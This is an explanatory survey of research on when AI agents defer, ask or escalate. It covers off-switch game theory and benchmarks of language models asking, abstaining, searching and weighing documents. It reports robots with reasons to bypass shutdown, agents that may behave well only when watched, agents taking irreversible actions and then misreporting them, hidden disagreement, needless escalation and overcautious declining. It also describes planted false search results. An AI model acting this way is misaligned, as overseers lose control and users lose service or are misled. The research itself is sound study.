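*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does not use a measure of distance. The agent holds many candidate models of the world and updates the probability of each from experience. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set level, say 95 per cent, and picks the plan with the best worst case among those models. To decide whether to defer, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this result beats the worst case of the agent's own plan by a random margin, or if that worst case is zero.

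They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if a mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and one action gives twice the reward, the agent learns to favour that one.

Their main safety theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even one its designers never thought to describe. The proof uses a "doomed" model that matches the real world except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then, the doomed model fits the evidence as well as the truth does, so experience cannot rule it out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it under consideration and gives any plan that would cause the event a worst case of zero. It then chooses another plan or defers to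 the mentor.

The theorem can require extreme pessimism. If the agent starts with 0.1 per cent of its belief in the doomed model, the theorem gives 99 per cent assurance only when the models it considers cover 99.999 per cent of its belief. The true model must also be among the candidates. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could run such an agent except with very simple sets of models. The theorem doesn't cover events that the mentor causes.

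### The off-switch game

A robot that cares only about finishing its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a human and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

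The basic result has four premises:

- The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.
- The robot is unsure whether the action would be good for her.
- She allows the action if it would be good for her and blocks it if it would be bad.
- Waiting costs nothing.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out some boxes from the attic. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the owner wants them gone, which would make throwing them out worth 10 to her, and a 30 per cent chance that she would hate to lose them, which would make it worth −10.

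| Robot's choice | She wants them gone (70%) | She wants to keep them (30%) | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth 3 more than acting because her veto prevents an average loss of 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, under these premises, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. The result requires her choice to depend on what she wants. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 2.

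### Where the result weakens

If the owner chooses wrongly 20 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 5, still more than acting at once. If she is wrong 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 3, so the robot should throw out the boxes without asking. When the stakes are equal on both sides and asking has no downside, the robot should ask if its confidence that acting is right is lower than her chance of choosing correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

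*The Off-Switch Game* analyses only one kind of human error, in which mistakes are more likely when less is at stake, and assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes both restrictions and shows that the robot's choice always depends on only five statistics.

The robot's confidence has a similar effect. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the owner wants the boxes gone, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. Her veto adds only 0.1, so if she errs 2 per cent of the time, the robot does better to act. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by it if she ever errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who signals her preferences and a robot that estimates them. It similarly concludes that, when the human is imperfect, the robot leaves the switch alone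 only if it is uncertain, and that even an uncertain robot may not.

The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a robot will sometimes avoid shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly rational person and both play as well as possible.

The attic example shows how this can happen. Suppose only the robot can see whether the boxes are mouldy, and only the owner knows whether they hold keepsakes. There is an even chance of each. Throwing out the boxes is worth 10 if they hold no keepsakes. If they do, it is worth −10 when the boxes are dry but 2 when they are mouldy, because the mould would spread. If the robot always waits for permission, the owner should refuse whenever there are keepsakes, since agreeing would lose 4 on average. When the boxes are mouldy, waiting is therefore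 worth 5 on average, while throwing them out at once is worth 6. They do best if the robot asks about dry boxes and throws out mouldy ones without asking, even though the owner makes no mistakes.

A robot that could tell the human what it knows would gain nothing by bypassing her. Garber and colleagues prove that more communication never makes the pair worse off. Counterintuitively, they also find that limited communication can make the robot defer to her less often than no communication at all.

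### An agent with nothing left to learn

The effect of confidence raises an objection to the whole approach. Every time the owner allows or blocks a plan, the robot learns something about what she wants. Once it has learned all it can from her, it has no further reason to wait, and the off switch stops working as a safeguard. In the mentor theorems, the same trend counts as success, because the agent is meant to become self-sufficient.

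A robot can be certain about what she wants and still be wrong, perhaps because none of its models included what she actually wants. Going ahead would do her no harm if the robot were right. If it were wrong, it would still have no reason to ask her, like the program in the bar that has settled on Ann, and it would have little reason to let her switch it off just when she most needed to.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that knowing what someone wants is different from knowing the facts. A robot that understands its owner's wishes perfectly could still do something disastrous if only she knows that the attic floor is rotten. The robot therefore has a reason to wait, provided it recognises that it may be missing facts. But it can also have a reason to bypass her when it knows facts she doesn't, as with the mouldy boxes.

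Designers could also try to make the doubt last. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers could give a robot starting beliefs that favour deferring. Accumulating evidence eventually outweighs ordinary starting beliefs. The doomed models of Cohen and Hutter are an exception, because no experience can refute them until the event happens. If disabling the off switch has never happened before, and the agent's models can represent it, Cohen and Hutter's theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do it. This is the strongest of the replies, but it relies on an agent that nobody can build at a useful scale.

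### What a deployment could check

The premises about the human are the easiest to check. A company can use its logs to see how often a supervisor replies in time. It can measure her error rate by planting good and bad proposals among the real ones and counting how many of each she judges wrongly. The planted proposals should include some that the system is very confident about, because in those cases even a small error rate can remove the system's reason to wait.

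The company can partly test local generalisation by taking pairs of past cases that the system treats as similar and asking the supervisor whether her answer to one would have been safe for the other. If not, either the premise or the system's measure of similarity is wrong. Finding no unsafe pairs is weaker evidence, because the dangerous exceptions may be rare. Deliberately unfamiliar test cases, like the moved coin in CoinRun, can also reveal a bad detector, but passing them doesn't prove that a detector is good.

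An agent can detect that the truth is missing from its models only when an answer contradicts all of them. The program in the bar would detect its error if an evening's outcome ruled out every pair on its list. But it sees outcomes only after it says "I don't know", so it could keep making the same confident mistake about Bob indefinitely. Checking a random sample of the cases the agent decides alone would catch some of these errors.

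No such test can show whether the agent's goal is to do what is best for the human. Plaut notes that nobody can observe an agent's goal directly, and that an agent may behave well only while people are watching. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Plaut therefore proposes asking for help as part of training, not as a way to catch a misaligned agent after release.

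## Experiments on language models: do they ask at the right time?

The agents in those proofs weigh the downside of asking a question because theorists defined them that way. Most language models have no such rule built in, so researchers can learn when they ask only by giving them test cases and a way to ask. A model can fail such a test by asking too rarely, too often, or with a question that doesn't get the missing information.

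### Thresholds that nobody chose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju built their tests from large datasets of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint (for example, that lenders had approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700) and made its prediction. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

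Because some hints were more reliable than others, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could measure how each model's escalation rate changed with its chance of being right. They fitted a straight line to each model's results and read off the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold. It was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano. By the formula for the escalation threshold, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error were about twice as bad as asking a question, and GPT-5-nano as if it were eleven times as bad, though neither model had been told how bad errors or questions were.

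Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds above 100 per cent, which is impossible for an accuracy and comes from extending the fitted line past the data. Thresholds this high mean that the two models tended to escalate even when they were very likely to be right. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger of two Qwen models had the higher threshold (81 against 56 per cent), while the larger of the two GPT-5 models had the lower one.

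The researchers then removed the hints, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. If a model escalated as often as it had with hints that made it 90 per cent accurate, they took its estimate to be 90 per cent. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 per cent). An overconfident model can still escalate often. Mixtral 8x7B's estimate was 97 per cent, far above its actual accuracy, yet it escalated most of the time. A company therefore has to measure both a model's confidence and its threshold for escalating.

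Factors other than expected accuracy also influenced whether the models escalated. Six of them escalated at least 68 per cent of ethical dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, with or without a hint.

### Arithmetic without self-knowledge

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75 per cent. They also let the models reason for longer before deciding. The table gives the share of cases in which each model correctly chose whether to escalate.

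| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, stated costs and longer reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The scores in the first row are partly due to luck, since a model that isn't given the costs cannot work out the threshold. Longer reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so the two effects cancelled out. To improve, it needed both the costs and longer reasoning. The runs with longer reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so those figures are less certain than the rest.

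Fine-tuning (further training on examples) raised the score to 100 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and wording, and to 98.3 per cent in the twelfth. The examples taught Qwen a fixed procedure: read the accuracy in the hint, do the calculation behind the shop's threshold, and escalate if asking is cheaper. The procedure also worked on the film task, which the training examples did not include.

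This shows that the model can do the arithmetic, but not that it can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, because the hint supplied that number. Without the hint, Qwen made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and used it in the calculation. It still chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time, but many of those cases were easy. If an error counts as much as fifty questions, for example, a model should ask for help even when it is 95 per cent sure, so mistaking 95 per cent for 80 doesn't change the right choice. When an error counted as much as four questions, the exact accuracy mattered, and the model chose correctly in only 48 to 68 per cent of cases. The assistant in the online shop also has to work without an accuracy figure, because nobody attaches one to a claim about a hospital stay.

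### Rewards that make guessing pay

A model might learn from practice how likely it is to be right. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The usual reward for a mathematics problem is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing earns more on average than admitting doubt, however poor the odds, as it does in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

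*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward, c, for using an explicit fallback. Depending on the task, the model might abstain, restore a database to its earlier state or pass the job to another system. Success still earns 1 and an error 0, so an attempt has a higher expected reward than the fallback only if its chance of success is above c. If c is 0.8, the fallback earns 0.2 less than success and an error earns 1 less, so an error is five times as bad as using the fallback.

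Simply adding this reward often fails. Arora and colleagues trained a small program to cross a maze with a safe square near the start. When the safe square gave a reward of 0.3 or more, the program soon learned under standard training to always go there. It no longer reached the goal, so it had no successes to learn from. When the reward was 0.1, the program stopped using the safe square.

Their remedy is to maximise a different quantity for each problem:

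(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(chance of avoiding an error)

The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so a model that stops succeeding altogether is pushed strongly to try again. Suppose a fraction s of a model's attempts at a problem succeed. The formula is highest if the model always attempts the problem when s is at least c, and otherwise attempts it a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − s) of the time. With c at 0.8 and a 10 per cent chance of success, the model should attempt the problem about 22 per cent of the time, whereas the simple reward would favour never trying.

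Arora and colleagues trained a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, to follow five levels of caution set by a sentence in the prompt. They tested it on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. When instructed to be optimistic and always answer, the model gave wrong answers to 79.1 per cent of the problems. When instructed to be careful and avoid guessing, it gave wrong answers to 8.9 per cent, and the share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

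Based on these figures, the careful model declined at least 73 per cent of the problems, leaving most of the work to whoever takes over. At most about two-thirds of its answers were right, which is below the 80 per cent at which answering is supposed to be worthwhile. It had learned to decline most of the problems it couldn't solve, but it still attempted some it should have declined.

The fallback reward also helped in a task with several steps. In Minesweeper, a puzzle in which one wrong move ends the game, the fallback was to avoid the mines without finishing the board. A model with no fallback reward won 67.4 per cent of games and hit a mine in 17.0 per cent. It hit more mines towards the end, when a safe move was unlikely to win but a gamble might. A model with a fallback reward of 0.5 won 77.4 per cent and hit a mine in 6.0 per cent. A reward of 0.25 reduced errors but did not increase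 wins.

Some of the caution carried over from mathematics to other subjects. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) contains about 35,000 questions on subjects such as history and medicine, and tests whether models decline the ones that have no reliable answer. According to *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), its results showed that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solves the problem. Arora and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unwarranted abstentions. Their model scored 0.472 when the prompt asked for a little caution and 0.677 when it asked for the most, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. They have not yet tried the method on coding agents or long tasks.

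### Long reasoning as a warning sign

A company that rents a model from its developer usually cannot retrain it in this way, but it can measure the length of the model's written reasoning. A model tends to reason for longer when a question is hard for it, so length can serve as a sign of doubt. The length doesn't cause errors, and making a model reason for longer generally improves its answers. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) sent a question to a human expert whenever the reasoning ran past a set length. They tested this on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a standard collection of mathematics problems.

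Handing over the 7.5 per cent of questions with the longest reasoning cut a large Qwen3 model's error rate on the rest from 2.8 per cent to below 1 per cent. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 5.8 to about 3 per cent, but the system had to hand over up to 20 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 showed no improvement. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI had optimised o3's reasoning in ways that weakened the link between the length of its reasoning and its uncertainty. These are 2025 models, and a company would have to check whether the link holds in a newer one.

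They also added a faster model that received each question first and could answer it, pass it to the slower model or send it straight to the expert. When the faster model handled 60 per cent of the questions, waiting times fell by more than a third with Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. But DeepSeek R1's average accuracy on the questions it answered itself fell from 96 to 91 per cent.

The calculations assume an expert who answers instantly and is always right, but a fallible expert could make the results worse. Qwen3 made only 14 errors on the 500 questions, and about ten to twelve of those were among the roughly 38 questions it handed over. It would therefore have got about 70 per cent of the 38 right by itself, so an expert who scored lower on them would have added errors. Zellinger and Thomson recommend choosing experts by their accuracy on the hard questions, since a good mathematician may be careless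 with routine ones.

### When a necessary fact is missing

Unlike competition problems, real instructions often leave out something needed for the task. A person might ask a database agent to count a racing team's "quick pit stops" without saying how quick they must be. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed, made vague or contradicted. The agent can question a second language model, which plays the part of a person and supplies a fact only if the question is directly about it. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant.

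The test measures recall, the share of the gaps that the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that address a gap. If an agent faces four gaps and asks ten questions, three of which each address a different gap, its recall is 75 per cent and its precision is 30 per cent. Low recall means that the agent asks too rarely.

| Model and task | Passed with all the facts | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
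|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

GPT-5.4 mostly asked too rarely. Its typical failure was to form a wrong belief about the task and work confidently from it. Gemini found more of the gaps in the database tasks, but nearly two-thirds of its questions missed. A miss can mean that the agent asked about something it could have looked up, which is asking too often, or that it asked a vague question about a real gap, which is asking the wrong question. Precision doesn't distinguish between the two. In 45 per cent of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck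 but submitted an answer without asking.

The pass rates are low partly because an agent must fill every gap to pass. If it had a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would find all four in about 14 per cent of attempts. Trinh and colleagues count a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds, which partly offsets this effect.

Asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem, because most gaps became visible only once work had begun. When Claude had to ask its questions after reading the database task but without opening the database, its recall fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

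Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, GPT 5.4 scored 10, GPT 6 Astra scored 65 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77. Muse Wonder 1.0 had the top score, 80. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks passed within three attempts. Progress has been uneven even among closely related models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 62, but the newer Gemini 4 Carbon scored 50. A pass rate does not measure how many useless questions a model asked.

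Training can improve the questions models ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for each question about missing information, deducted a third as much for each other question, and added a reward for the share of the missing information it identified. Both recall and precision rose. Training only on database tasks also improved questions about software, and training only on software tasks improved questions about databases, which suggests that the skill is partly general.

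Other tests with software tasks suggest that models have trouble both recognizing when to ask and using what they are told. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user reveals the requirements bit by bit, which roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models. Failing to ask was rarely the only reason. The agents also forgot requirements they had received and introduced new bugs as feedback accumulated.

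### Stopping too late

When an agent can change things, asking the right question may not help if it has already acted. Liu and colleagues wrote 263 pairs of tasks to test this. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one version but refuse or ask in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records. The agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

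The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 per cent. The test predates the models that lead the HiL-Bench table. On average, the models were right in 81 per cent of the cases where they should act and 59 per cent of those where they should stop. Gemini was right in 90.5 per cent of the cases where it should act and 65.4 per cent of those where it should stop, while Claude was right in 76.5 and 79.0 per cent. Claude's lower score in the cases where it should act doesn't prove that it was too cautious, because an agent can also fail those by doing the job badly.

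Some agents acted first and declined afterwards. When a customer asked to cancel a flight and rebook, with contradictory instructions for the new booking, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Across the whole test, in 115 cases, or 2.6 per cent of those where they should have stopped, agents took the action and then spoke as if they hadn't. These cases are few but particularly harmful, because the customer loses the flight and may believe that nothing has happened.

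When the problem emerged only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had already shown the agent the evidence. Higher stakes made little difference. In their replies, the models declined 63 per cent of the tasks that would change something and 62 per cent of those that were only requests for information. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low.

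### Needless transfers

The opposite failure is to transfer a case to a human when the agent should have settled it. Customer-service simulations can reveal this failure because their written policies specify when a transfer is appropriate. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, simulates airline, retail and telecoms customers. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave these customers mistaken ideas about how to solve their problems, and made some of them insist on those ideas.

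In one conversation, a passenger demanded compensation for a flight that had already landed. The agent checked the booking and correctly refused. The passenger asked whether the agent was calling them a liar and demanded a supervisor, and the agent transferred them. Its reasoning included the policy and the conclusion that further argument was unhelpful. The benchmark counts the transfer as a failure because the supervisor learns nothing new and the answer should stay the same. A real airline might prefer to have a person deal with someone so angry.

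Wu and colleagues give this as an example, not as a measure of how often it happens. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) does give figures for an agent that sorts and routes customers' problems. When its developers tested it on synthetic scenarios, precision and recall for handing over to a person were each above 90 per cent, so fewer than one transfer in ten was needless and the agent missed fewer than one in ten of the necessary ones. Such figures also depend on what counts as a transfer. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live test of another assistant in which replies routing customers to a person fell from 5.60 to 3.08 per cent while actual handoffs barely changed.

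Agents in the study by Wu and colleagues also kept quiet when they should have objected. In about 92 per cent of conversations, the agents disagreed with the customer's mistaken idea in their private reasoning. In 23 to 34 per cent of those conversations, depending on which of three Gemini models was used, the agent never told the customer that it disagreed. Adding a general warning about misleading suggestions to the instructions recovered only some of the lost performance.

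Simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues checked telecoms conversations by hand and found eight errors by the simulated customer. In all eight, the customer agreed to a transfer but ended the chat before the agent could make it, which can leave the agent with a failure it did not cause. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared simulated customers with 483 recorded sessions in which real people used the same agent. Existing simulators didn't reproduce the agent's success rate or pattern of failures with real people, even when their messages sounded human. An agent may therefore make more or fewer needless transfers with real customers than it does in simulation.

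## Experiments on looking things up: documents, search and maps

A search is inexpensive and takes seconds, so it makes sense for a system to try one before interrupting a person. But a search can go wrong at several steps before it returns an answer.

### One question through a search

Suppose the online shop's assistant has to check whether the thirty-day limit applies to a customer who was in hospital. The shop keeps its handbook, older editions and records of past disputes in a document store. Many systems search such a store by meaning. A program converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It does the same with the query, ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's, and gives the top few to the language model, which writes the answer.

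| Step | When it goes well | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide to search | The assistant searches, because its training did not cover this shop's rules. | It answers from memory that shops usually make exceptions for illness. |
| 2. Form a query | It searches for exceptions to the time limit for reporting damage. | It searches for "hospital" and finds the terms for selling lamps to hospitals. |
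| 3. Rank the passages | The current damage policy comes first. | An old edition with a sixty-day limit comes first, because its wording is closer to the query. |
| 4. Read them | It finds the thirty-day rule and no exception for illness. | In the record of an old dispute, it mistakes the customer's argument for the supervisor's ruling. |
| 5. Answer or abstain | It concludes that the documents don't settle the question, and escalates. | It takes the thirty-day rule as a complete answer and refuses the refund. |

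### Deciding whether to search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested when five commercial products, each with its maker's own search tool, chose to search. Half of the 400 multiple-choice questions were common knowledge, and half came from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models had probably not seen in training. One of the news questions was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi.

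GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 per cent of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 general ones. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions. It got 38 of those right, so search worked well when the model used it. On 90 of the others, it didn't search and declined to answer.

The wording of some questions helped the models judge when to search. About 58 per cent of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one of the general questions did. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching when a search is needed, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with such a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. A customer who asks about the thirty-day limit gives no such cue, even if the shop changed its policy last week. The comparison between products is rough, because each model answered each question only once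 and GPT-5 mini, unlike the others, was never given an instruction that discouraged searching.

Other systems search too much, partly because of how developers train them. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a needless search does not lower it. *SAAS* (2026) found that under such training, the model came to search by default and the share of redundant search steps rose to about half.

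Extra searches waste time and can make a model worse at recognising questions that have no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) varied the limit on how many rounds of searching o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, could do, from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven. Its accuracy on unanswerable questions, which it should have declined to answer, fell as the limit rose.

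### Finding and reading the right page

Legal research is a hard test of the middle steps because legal databases contain many documents that are no longer correct, or are correct only in other jurisdictions. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three research tools built on the databases of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The companies' marketing had promised that the tools would avoid hallucinations or provide "hallucination-free" citations. The researchers graded every answer by hand and counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said.

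| Tool | Accurate answers | Hallucinated answers | Hallucinations with poor retrieval | With an inapplicable source | With a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | about 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

The causes overlap, so the last three columns don't add up to 100. The rest of the answers were incomplete, usually because the tool declined to answer or gave no citation. GPT-4 without a database hallucinated more often than any of the three tools.

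Ask Practical Law AI retrieved the wrong material when the researchers asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. It found documents on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was worded around dismissal, but answering it required the law of negligence, which the tool needed to identify before searching. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching vehicles as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool retrieved a relevant passage but credited a court with a policy that the defendant had announced.

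Westlaw's tool also repeated points from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the answer first and then removed citations to any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard removed the citations, which were the only clue that would have led a lawyer to the error.

Those results are from spring 2024. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* collected answers to 200 legal research questions from three specialist products, ChatGPT, and lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. The AI products scored 74 to 78 per cent and the lawyers 69 per cent, on a scale that combined accuracy, citations and presentation. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. The results show that a system with search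 can now match or beat a lawyer on many ordinary research questions, and the best models have advanced considerably since the test. Lexis and Westlaw did not take part, and companies could withdraw before publication, so the results don't show whether the tools from the 2024 study have improved.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of documents sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence that says Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient.

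Joren and colleagues compared how often models declined to answer with and without retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 per cent of questions without documents and 52 per cent with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100 to 19 per cent, and for GPT-4o from 34 to 31 per cent. Much of this drop is what retrieval is meant to achieve, since many of the documents contained the answer. But when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The researchers suggest that having any documents at all may make a model more confident.

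A system that declined whenever the documents were insufficient would withhold many correct answers. The stronger models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly, sometimes because they could answer without the documents and sometimes because the documents supplied the one missing piece. Joren and colleagues combined a second model's judgement of whether the documents were sufficient with the first model's own confidence, and had the system decline when the combined score was low. Among the questions the system answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2 to 10 per cent, though the method did not help a weak model on a difficult set of questions.

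Xie and colleagues tested nine models, with and without search, on answerable questions and on questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, and what the capital of Georgia is, which could mean the country or the American state. Across the nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that models recognised from about 54 to 48 per cent. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, so for most models the gain from search was much larger than the loss.

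Documents seldom state that something is unknown. Of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13 to 22 per cent contained any sign that there was no answer. The models declined to answer at least 89 per cent of the time when every document retrieved for a question contained such a sign, but less than 20 per cent of the time when every document seemed to support an answer.

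The shop could therefore add a line to its handbook: "This policy does not cover illness. Ask a supervisor." That would work only if the search found it. When Xie and colleagues added such artificial documents to the collection, the rate at which six models correctly declined to answer rose only from 50.2 to 53.8 per cent, possibly because the new documents ranked too low. Telling the models they were allowed to decline raised the rate to 60.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Showing them examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4 per cent and lowered accuracy on those questions by 1.8 points.

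### When the model and the document disagree

A model can adopt a wrong answer from a document even when its own answer was right. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models on 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and altered the answer in the document that each model received. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's answer 61 per cent of the time. Claude Opus, another model from early 2024, did so 31 per cent of the time. When the document was right and the model was wrong, both adopted the document's answer 90 per cent of the time, so Claude's greater resistance to false documents did not reduce its use of correct ones.

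Models accepted small errors in documents more readily than large ones. GPT-4o accepted a document that gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, as 45 mg instead of 30 mg, but not one that gave it as 300 mg. Models were also more likely to adopt a document's answer when they were less confident in their own.

Telling a model to check a passage before answering from it often backfired in *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), which tested this on 3,629 questions about recent events. The ordinary prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and give whichever answer it believed. The "verify" prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer from it or decline. The table gives results for events that happened before the models' training ended.

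| Model | False answers adopted, ordinary prompt | False answers adopted, "verify" prompt | Correct with a true passage, ordinary prompt | Correct with a true passage, "verify" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

The "verify" prompt made the models perform worse with both false and true passages. A well-written false passage is relevant and consistent, so it passes a check for those qualities. The model's own knowledge would have exposed it, but the prompt had told the model to answer from the passage. In a further test on newer events, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking the models to check it made all five adopt false answers more often.

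Another prompt included a warning that passages might be misleading and an instruction to prefer the model's own knowledge. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had abandoned for false ones under the "verify" prompt. When the passages were true, accuracy stayed within one point of accuracy under the ordinary prompt.

This remedy depends on the model knowing something about the subject. For events after their training, the models adopted between 72 and 94 per cent of false answers under the ordinary prompt, and the warning reduced o4-mini's rate only from 82.3 to 75.2 per cent. An assistant learned nothing about a shop's handbook in training either, so it has little to compare a wrong page with. The shop has to keep the handbook correct, because it can't count on the assistant to notice an error.

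### Planted and corrupted sources

Some false passages are planted deliberately. Anyone who can edit a document store, or get a web page to rank highly in a search, can put one in front of a model. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested six leading models on a small artificial internet with one plausible false article at the top of the search results. Their accuracy collapsed, even though they could open any number of truthful articles, and they did little extra searching.

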